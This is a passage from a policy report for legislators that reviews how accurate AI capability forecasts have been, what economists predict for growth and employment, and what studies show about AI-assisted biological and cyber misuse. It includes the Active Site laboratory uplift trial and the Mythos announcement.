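Todd blames two mistakes for most of the low forecasts. The first is treating progress on a test as a matter of adding points. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 10% to 20% takes as long as going from 2% to 4%, because both double the score. Suppose a model scores 2% today and 4% in six months. A forecaster who adds two points every six months expects 12% two and a half years from today, while one who doubles the score every six months expects 64%.

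Doubling can't go on forever, because no model can score above 100%. A better method is to track the odds, which are the share of problems a model solves divided by the share it fails. Going from 2% to 50% multiplies the odds by 49, and so does going from 50% to 98%. If the odds grow at a steady rate, the score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. This would help explain why forecasts were too low when scores started near zero. It also shows how forecasts can be too high near the top, as they were on SWE-bench Verified, where some respondents assumed that a score already rising quickly would soon reach the limit.

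The second mistake was in choosing which trend to extend. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Greenblatt put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 11 and the faster one by about 42. Extrapolating the trend is therefore less simple than it appears from the tournament's results, because the forecaster has to decide when the trend began.

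Superforecasters probably had a further handicap, the habit of expecting things to stay roughly as they are. That habit works well on most questions about politics or war, and may be part of how they earned their records, but it leads to poor forecasts when the measured quantity doubles several times before the question closes. This is only a guess about how they reasoned, but it fits the tournament, where they were the most sceptical group about AI and no worse than the experts overall.

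### How far to trust the record

Legislators have several reasons to be careful about moving every date in the experts' forecasts forward, even though all this might suggest doing so.

Forecasts that are too low can be identified before their deadlines. If a panel expects a score of 14% at the end of 2026 and a model scores 33% in December 2025, the forecast is already known to be wrong. A forecast of 60% could not be judged too high until the end of 2026. A count taken before the deadlines will therefore overstate the share of underestimates. This bias affects the tournament's resolved questions less, because most of them closed on a fixed date, and they also show more underestimates than overestimates.

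The choice of questions also matters. Forecasters like questions with clear answers, which tests marked by a computer provide. Companies also like such tests, because they can train their models to do well on them. Progress may be faster there than in work that is hard to mark, which few of these forecasts cover. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, whose tidy tasks give quick feedback and don't much resemble research on millions of lines of code.

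Most of the graders also had a stake in the results. Todd graded Todd's own forecasts, and Kokotajlo's group graded its own scenario. They were open about their failures, but even an honest grader's choices can change the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking the median 84%. Time horizons were slightly ahead of a central projection from the group's 2025 model, but at only two thirds of the pace in its published graph, which contained an error.

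Finally, the record is short, and nearly all of it covers a single boom in which companies kept increasing their spending and every method kept working. If investment fell sharply in 2027, people who had learnt from this record to raise all their forecasts would all overestimate progress.

The record gives legislators reason to distrust any assurance that a capability is many years away, particularly if it rests on how badly models do now. A score of 2% on some dangerous task is weak evidence that a model won't score 50% before a law takes effect. The record gives much weaker support to predictions that a capability will arrive by a particular early date. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which situations to prepare for, and deciding in advance which events would make planners reconsider. Their examples are AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks,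 or automating more than half of AI research. Legislators could use such events as the conditions in if-then rules.

### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of when AI will match people at most work have changed often enough that the changes are themselves informative. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who gave a combined 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. Their median date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. Even well-calibrated researchers could have learnt something important in that year, and ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. But a date that moves 13 years in one year is a poor basis for a law with a fixed timetable.

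In spring 2026, the median expert on LEAP's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. After including the 20% chance of no such agreement, experts think AGI becomes more likely than not by a date between 2050 and 2065. Leaders of the biggest AI companies have predicted human-level AI much sooner, between 2026 and 2029, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

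The panellists also disagreed widely, which a median doesn't show. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. OpenAI published its solution to one of these problems about a year after the panel answered. The least optimistic quarter was probably too sceptical about mathematics, although an event with a 30% chance of happening within 15 years can still happen in the first year.

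People also misquote the panel. Its first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that events most resembled the rapid scenario. A panellist who was sure that progress would be slow might still expect a fifth of colleagues to choose the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute changed the wording after critics pointed this out, but the simpler version is hard to correct once a briefing paper has quoted it.

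The forecasters who expected the most progress have also had to revise their forecasts to keep up with it. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August he had moved it to November 2027. His colleague Eli Lifland, using the same model, forecast January 2030, with a 10% chance that such AI would not arrive until after 2070.

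In the autumn METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that below 4%. They all now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

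In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are updating too quickly on METR's estimate, which concerns AI research inside one company. People who expect superintelligence to take decades mostly doubt a later step, in which an AI that excels at AI research masters every other field, perhaps because data from those fields is slow to collect. METR did not measure anything relevant to that step. This argument seems logically sound, but the estimate is still strong evidence on the narrower question of automated AI research. A legislature that wants to regulate such research has reason to hurry, even if it thinks no one can predict when superintelligence will arrive.

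### What 2030 will settle

The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, their Brier scores will be about 0.98 and 0.83, a second serious failure for both groups. If he hasn't, both scores will be below 0.01 and will hardly distinguish the groups. Other questions concern spending on computing research, the share of software in American output and how many people in rich countries are working or looking for work, so the tournament will begin to test forecasts of AI's effects as well as its capabilities.

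The Forecasting Research Institute also hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over eight, and whether the best medium-term forecasters hold distinctive views about catastrophe. A strong link between accuracy and views about catastrophe would give legislators their first good reason to prefer one side's risk estimates because of its record. If there is still no link, legislators will have to judge the estimates by the arguments for them. Either way, it will be too early to score forecasts of human extinction by 2100, and many of the bills now before Congress and state legislatures will have passed or failed years before the results arrive.

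## Whether capable AI has changed jobs and growth as predicted

Even a legislator who knew that AI would outperform people at most tasks by 2030 would not know how the economy would change. When researchers asked economists to assume roughly this much progress, the typical forecast was growth of a little over 3% a year, a rate the United States has often reached. The effects economists have measured so far are modest. Young people are finding it harder to get hired in occupations where AI is useful, but total employment has kept growing, and economists dispute how much of the hiring slowdown AI has caused.

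### What economists expect if AI progresses rapidly

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Respondents made overall forecasts, as well as forecasts under each of three scenarios for how capable AI might be by 2030.

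In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle nearly all five-day programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does years of research in months or even days. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, and the scenarios don't specify how widely people use AI. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

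The table gives each group's median forecasts for the United States, first overall and then assuming rapid progress. It combines the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts". Growth is the annual average over five years, and labour force participation is the share of adults who are working or looking for work.

| | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
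| Economists | 2.5%, rapid 3.3% | 2.5%, rapid 3.5% | 58.3%, rapid 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5%, rapid 3.7% | 3.0%, rapid 5.3% | 60.0%, rapid 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5%, rapid 3.7% | 2.5%, rapid 4.0% | 58.2%, rapid 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4%, rapid 3.5% | 2.8%, rapid 4.5% | 60.0%, rapid 57.7% |

Karger and colleagues put growth under rapid AI progress at around 4% a year for the expert groups combined. That is close to the average for 1951 to 1973, the long boom after the Second World War, and far below the 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed. Even so, at the economists' rates, the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 with rapid progress than under their overall forecast.

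The jobs forecast is gloomier, with labour force participation falling seven percentage points, from 62% in early 2026 to 55%. Economists expected a fall of 2.8 points even with slow AI progress, mainly because the population is ageing. The remaining 4.2 points equal about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million lost jobs.

Economists expected unemployment to change much less. Their overall forecast for 2030 was 5%, compared with 6% if progress is rapid. The two forecasts are compatible because people who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed, so a legislature that watched only the unemployment rate could miss most of the damage.

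The economists expected only moderate growth, mainly because they thought AI would spread slowly through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument from the history of electricity. The economists forecast that workers would use generative AI in 10% of working hours in 2030, and in only 24% even if AI could by then do most jobs. Their other reasons included shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and falling immigration.

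### Why the forecasts differ

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. To test this, Karger and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each economist's median and range, pooled the curves, and divided up the variance, a measure of spread. Some of the variance lies between scenarios, because growth depends on how capable AI becomes, and the rest lies within scenarios, because growth would be uncertain even if everyone knew how capable AI would be. They then split each part into each economist's own uncertainty and disagreement among economists.

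| Source of variance in economists' forecasts of growth, 2025–29 | Share |
|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Individual uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Economists disagreed roughly 50 times as much about the effects of a given level of AI as about which level to expect. The gap was even wider for labor force participation in 2050, where disagreement about effects accounted for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about the level of AI accounted for 0.2%. But most of the variance in the growth forecasts came from economists' uncertainty about their own answers.

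A rough calculation shows why economists' views on the pace of AI made so little difference to their overall growth forecasts. Averaging the slow and moderate scenarios by their probabilities gives growth of about 2.3%, one percentage point below the rapid scenario. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%, a gap that changes expected growth by only about 0.13 points. But when the same economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%.

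Forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low, so 14% may be too low. By the economists' figures, raising it to 50% would add only about 0.35 percentage points to expected growth. If the economists are right about what rapid progress would do, a better capability forecast would therefore be of little use to a finance ministry.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist, estimates that realistic adoption of AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most of the tasks AI can help with are low in value or hard to automate reliably. Other economists have built models in which AI automates research as well as production, so that each advance speeds up the next and growth keeps accelerating. Nobody has a record of forecasting an economy in which AI does this. The survey also showed participants charts of past growth, which may have pulled their answers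 towards historical rates.

Economists could also accept the same scenario but imagine different capabilities. In the rapid scenario, one might picture excellent software with clumsy robots and another something much more powerful. Karger and colleagues think such differences explain little of the result, because the written answers described broadly similar worlds. The sample is a bigger worry because only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and location made little difference.

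A later survey supports the main finding. In February 2026, LEAP's panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than these participants had, but its economic forecasts were similar.

### What Hinton and Amodei predicted

People who warn publicly about jobs tend to predict what AI will be able to do and then assume its effect on employment. In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. He later conceded that the remark was too broad and applied only to reading images. His advice also assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists if the forecast came true. The growth in the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff is evidence against that assumption, though one large hospital cannot represent a whole profession. If medical schools had followed the advice, patients would have gone without doctors whom hospitals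 turned out to want.

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. It is too early to call the forecast wrong, since the five years end in 2030. Nobody will be able to give it a Brier score, because Amodei said "could" and gave no probability. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the AI experts in Karger's survey, many of them employees of AI companies, gave a median forecast of 8% unemployment in 2050. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has said there has been less job displacement than he expected by now.

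The American labour force is about 167 million people, so raising unemployment from 5% to 10% would put over eight million more people out of work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports one of the larger recent estimates of the change so far, that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 trend would have produced. If AI had caused the whole shortfall and everyone affected were looking for work, AI would have raised unemployment by about 0.9 percentage points. The researchers who made the estimate warn that high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the shortfall.

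### What payroll records show

Nobody records which jobs have been lost to AI, so economists compare occupations where AI could do a lot of the work with those where it could do little. They often use an exposure score that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. A task counts as directly exposed if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half as much if the model would need extra software to do so. Suppose a bookkeeper has 20 tasks, and a model could halve the time for six on its own and for another eight with extra software. The score is (6 + 0.5 × 8) ÷ 20, or 0.5.

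A high score does not mean firms will need fewer bookkeepers, since cheaper bookkeeping may attract more clients. The score also does not measure whether anyone in the occupation uses AI.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, applied these scores to a sample of records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure and divided them into fifths. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed fifths was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10). In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

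Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, although they should have suffered too if demand for software or customer service had collapsed. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth. People already in these jobs were leaving less often than before, so the shortfall among young workers came from reduced hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly had Claude do tasks for them, but not in those where they mostly used it to help with their own work. This is the best evidence in the paper that AI is a cause, because it is hard to see why high interest rates or remote work would produce the same pattern.

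Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the relative fall in young people's employment, and their paper also contains evidence against that explanation. In a separate comparison using firms with records back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. The gap halved to 9 points once the researchers allowed for each occupation's share of college graduates. Allowing for interest rates and remote work as well left 8 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in these data. But adjusting for the share of graduates may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is particularly good at the written knowledge that colleges teach. Employment in the more and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's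 records than in national surveys.

### Studies that find less

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked large Danish surveys of chatbot use to government employment records, so they could see which people and workplaces actually used AI. Most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots, and workers reported being more productive. But Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Employers had mostly reorganised tasks, for instance by giving workers AI output to check.

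According to Karger and colleagues, an earlier version of the Danish study found a similar decline among young workers, but the decline was not tied to whether their firms had adopted AI. This weakens the case that AI is the cause, because if AI were replacing juniors, the firms using it should show the largest declines. AI could still be the cause if firms stop hiring juniors in anticipation of it, before they adopt it.

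Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, studied 154 million employment records and 1.25 billion job advertisements from 41 countries. They found that juniors became a smaller share of staff at the foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI than at comparable firms, mainly because the affiliates employed more senior people. Total employment at the affiliates may have grown slightly. A falling junior share can therefore come mostly from growth in senior jobs rather than from job losses.

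Several American studies use the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. Fairlie and Wu used it to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, which they thought might be the first summer when enough firms used AI for an effect to appear. They found no significant rise in unemployment among these graduates compared with graduates of the same age in the previous four summers, older graduates, or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

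Economists at two regional Federal Reserve banks found larger effects, but did not agree on how they happened. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Cleveland Fed study published in November, reports that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations were not losing jobs any faster, but were taking longer to find new ones. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a Dallas Fed study, found instead that fewer young people were entering exposed occupations directly from outside the workforce, as many students do when they graduate.

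The direction of the evidence has also changed over time. The American think tank EIG (2025) found that unemployment rose faster for the least exposed workers than for the most exposed between 2022 and early 2025, the reverse of Kaymak's Cleveland result. The two studies need not conflict, because Kaymak had over a year more data and may have measured exposure differently. But the change shows that basing a law on either finding would have been risky.

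The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, studies whether the mix of occupations is changing. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most vulnerable occupations' share of employment should be shrinking. The lab's first report found that the mix was mostly stable over 33 months. Its update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

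### How these findings can all be true

A large gap among young workers can coexist with almost no change in national figures. In an invented economy of 10,000 workers, for example, 900 are aged 22 to 25. Firms in exposed occupations stop replacing some of the juniors who move on, and most of the people they would have hired take other jobs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Young people in exposed occupations | 500 | 445 |
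| Young people in other occupations | 400 | 440 |
| Older workers | 9,100 | 9,100 |
| Young people left without a job | 0 | 15 |

Employment of young people has fallen by 11% in exposed occupations and grown by 10% elsewhere, so the calculation in *Canaries* gives a relative shortfall of 19%. But only 15 of the 900 young people are out of work. If eight of them return to college and seven look for a job, unemployment across the economy rises by less than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody has lost a job, and the share of workers in exposed occupations changes by about half a percentage point, which a study of the occupational mix could easily miss.

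The example also shows how people could misread the 19%. Here it corresponds to 55 fewer jobs for young people in exposed occupations, but 40 of the people affected found work elsewhere, which widened the gap by raising employment in the comparison group. Something similar may be happening in the real data, where total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between more and less exposed occupations, but that measure doesn't count graduates whose first job is in a less exposed occupation.

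Fairlie and Wu could have missed such an effect for other reasons. Their graduates include nurses and teachers, whose job prospects may have little to do with AI. A household survey also includes few people in a narrow age group, which makes the estimates imprecise. If AI began to reduce hiring gradually in 2023, the summers they used for comparison already include part of the effect.

*Aggregate or Structural?*, a Richmond Fed study by Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), examines why Americans were leaving unemployment more slowly in March 2026 than in July 2023. The slowdown was sharpest among people with steady work histories in occupations exposed to AI. But this group was small and accounted for at most a third of the slowdown, while less exposed workers accounted for about half. Borovičková and Macaluso conclude that AI was important but not dominant. Even this conclusion may be too strong,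 because an occupation's exposure to AI does not show that its employers used it.

California's figures fit the example least well. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows claims for unemployment insurance, which mostly come from people who have lost jobs. The California Policy Lab (2026) reports no AI-related job loss across all the state's claims. But claims from college-educated workers in exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and were still high in May 2026. Claims from exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area rose sharply. These increases suggest some layoffs as well as slower hiring, though they might also reflect a slump in the technology industry, which is unusually large there.

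AI has probably contributed to the slowdown in hiring young people for jobs exposed to AI, though the studies do not yet show how much. They do show that AI had not caused mass unemployment by the autumn of 2026, despite its rapid improvement.

### Growth figures

AI's effects are even harder to detect in growth. The American economy grew by an average of 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, and economists' overall forecast for 2025 to 2029 is 2.5%. Ordinary ups and downs would hide a difference that small. The median economist's range for growth with rapid AI progress, 1.2% to 5.5%, also overlaps heavily with the overall range, 1% to 4%. Fitting normal curves to these ranges suggests that growth of 3.3% would be about as likely without rapid progress as with it.

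Spending on AI also raises GDP before AI has made anyone more productive. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that five big technology companies invested $448 billion in 2025, equal to about 1.5% of the American economy, although some of that money went abroad. Legislators who see strong growth during a data centre construction boom cannot assume that AI is transforming the rest of the economy, or that growth will last when construction slows. Productivity figures are a better guide, but economists expect only a small change there too. Their median forecast is that total factor productivity growth, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain, will rise from 1% a year to 1.2% by 2030.

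### Which policies people support, and whom they would reach

Karger and colleagues asked participants whether the United States should adopt each of several policies. The table gives the share who said yes.

| Policy | Economists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining support for displaced workers, up to $25,000 a year | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of former pay for up to 18 months | 62.3% | 64.0% |
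| Basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The public was four times as likely as economists to want a job guarantee, even though the two groups made similar forecasts for growth and participation. Economists opposed the guarantee even though they expected it to raise participation more than any other policy. Most of them supported better unemployment benefits, which they expected to have no effect on growth or participation, some because they thought the benefits would help keep society stable. More accurate forecasts would probably not end the disagreement between economists and the public, which is largely about what government should do.

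Some evidence supports retraining. Karger and colleagues cite a study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lose jobs to foreign competition. The programme shortened unemployment by more than three months on average and raised participants' total earnings by over $18,000.

However, the two policies that economists like best are for people who have lost a job, while the clearest effect in the data is on people trying to find their first. A new graduate has not been displaced from a job and has no former pay on which to base a benefit. Unless legislators made first-time jobseekers eligible, these laws could fail to help the group with the strongest claim to it. Borovičková and Macaluso make the related point that retraining aimed at exposed occupations would not reach most of the people who are taking longer to find work.

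Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants the government to aim for full employment instead of compensating people for lost jobs. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Those jobs would help graduates whatever caused the shortage of work, which is an advantage while economists still disagree about the cause. But the plan depends on productivity gains that have hardly appeared yet.

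### Which data would settle the matter

The most useful data the United States lacks would link each employer's use of AI to its hiring records, as in Denmark, but would cover many more firms and include information on entry-level jobs. Researchers could then check whether firms that adopted AI cut junior hiring more than similar firms that did not. This comparison would still not be conclusive, because some firms may adopt AI when they are already planning to shrink, and others may hold back on hiring because they expect to adopt it later. Chandar and Klein Teeselink reduced the first problem by comparing firms before and after their parent companies adopted AI.

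Existing data can still narrow the explanations. If high interest rates or the end of the pandemic boom caused the gap among young workers, it should shrink as those influences fade. So far it has kept widening, long after interest rates peaked. If AI is the main cause, the gap should probably spread to people in their late twenties. *Canaries* finds hints of this. Among firms with records since 2021, workers aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed occupations trail those in the least exposed by about 7 points. Among firms with records since 2018, the gap is about 5 points and could be due to chance.

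Researchers will be able to compare summer hiring of graduates in 2027 and 2028 with 2026, so they may have a fairly good answer about entry-level hiring by the end of 2028. Amodei's unemployment forecast runs until 2030. If unemployment in exposed occupations is not well above the rate in other occupations by 2028, it would have to rise very suddenly in the last two years for the forecast to come true. Growth will take longer still to judge, because the five-year average for 2025 to 2029 won't be available until 2030 and will include several years of data centre construction.

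## Warnings about biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the evidence since

Legislators who want to know whether warnings of severe misuse were right have to rely on experiments, companies' disclosures and forecasts. Governments publish employment figures every month, but nobody publishes a comparable count of attempted biological attacks, and companies often don't disclose that they have been hacked.

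The warnings about hacking have proved fairly accurate, while those about biological weapons look premature. Models now answer hard virology questions better than most specialists, but the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices from using them. The table separates what AI can do, what people have tried to do with it and what damage has followed, as of early December 2026.

| | Capability | Attempted misuse | Harm |
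|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Strong on computer-based tests, unproven in the laboratory | Suspicious cases that are hard to interpret | No publicly known case |
| Hacking | Strong in outsiders' tests | By criminals and states | Real, but AI's share is unknown |
| Breaking encryption | Asserted by two companies and two governments, with no public evidence | No publicly known case | No publicly known case |

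### How researchers measure uplift in biology

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways to assess whether a model would help an attacker. Automated tests compare the model's score on a set of questions with experts' scores. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and judge how useful the model's answers are. In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI, then compare how well the two groups do. Only the trial measures uplift directly, because it includes a group working without AI.

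Question-and-answer tests are much quicker, and models have done very well on them. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about problems in laboratory work. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% in 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists.

A low score on such a test used to be reassuring. METR (2026), a post by a researcher who worked on the large laboratory trial, points out that models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the tests can no longer rule out danger. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because a person still has to understand its advice and carry it out.

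### A capability that arrived early

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a scholarly review, reports limited evidence from early controlled studies that general-purpose models added much to what people could do with the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an early trial in which GPT-4 had no statistically significant effect, though few people took part. Nearly all of the early studies tested planning and finding information. Trials in real laboratories were rare and tiny. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one, a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done biological laboratory work.

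In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

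After o3's result was public, the institute asked 77 forecasters and experts almost the same question, and their median answer was still 0.3% a year, not the 1.5% that the earlier conditional forecast implied. The two groups were not identical, and the second question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Even so, people may be poor at predicting how an event will change their minds. Legislators who base if-then rules on conditional forecasts should allow for this possibility.

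In the 2025 study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Screening would be useful whichever model an attacker used, so the case for it depends less on knowing how capable AI is.

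### The largest laboratory trial

Between June and August 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest trial of novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without their usual safety filters. Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks.

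The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 77 respondents to predict the results before they came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions with the results.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
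| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI matched top virologists on a test years earlier than experts had expected, but it helped people in a laboratory much less than they had expected.

The trial was too small to rule out a benefit from AI. Only nine people completed the core tasks, five without AI and four with it, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This largely rules out a very big effect from mid-2025 models, but a modest one remains quite likely.

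Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Since bad advice as well as a lack of hands-on skill held novices back, newer models may help them more, and the trial's result may already be out of date.

Novices gain a lot from AI when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" appears to be a ratio of odds, and the accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. AI did not help on one set of long virology questions.

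### What would settle the biology dispute

Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be the most useful next step. The first trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum compared with the harm a needless law or a missed danger could do, and a METR author suggests running such trials about twice a year. Four new frontier models came out during the first trial, so a trial can't precede every release.

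In Parry and colleagues' survey, the respondents' median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, against 5% of the others. A trial of the original size could easily detect a gap that wide. But the respondents expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 11% from one of 6.6%, researchers would need at least 500 people in each group.

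The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial that compared a new model with Kimi K3, which was already available, rather than with the internet alone. The result was not statistically significant. Comparing a new model with an existing one helps a regulator decide whether one more release adds much danger, but the regulator also needs the comparison with the internet alone, because the first can hide a gradual build-up. If each of five successive models made an attacker 20% more likely to succeed than the one before, the fifth would make success about 2.5 times as likely as it was before the first, even though no single release looked alarming.

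Novices may also be the wrong people to test. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic blocked these uses although no law required it to. Much legitimate biology looks dangerous out of context, so the cases don't prove that a weapons programme existed, but they suggest that trained people deserve at least as much attention as novices. METR's author wants researchers to start designing trials with experts now, because these will be harder to run.

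### Mythos and the outside review

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Most people could not try the model, so sceptics had little evidence to judge it by. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes one who thought the announcement "smells overhyped".

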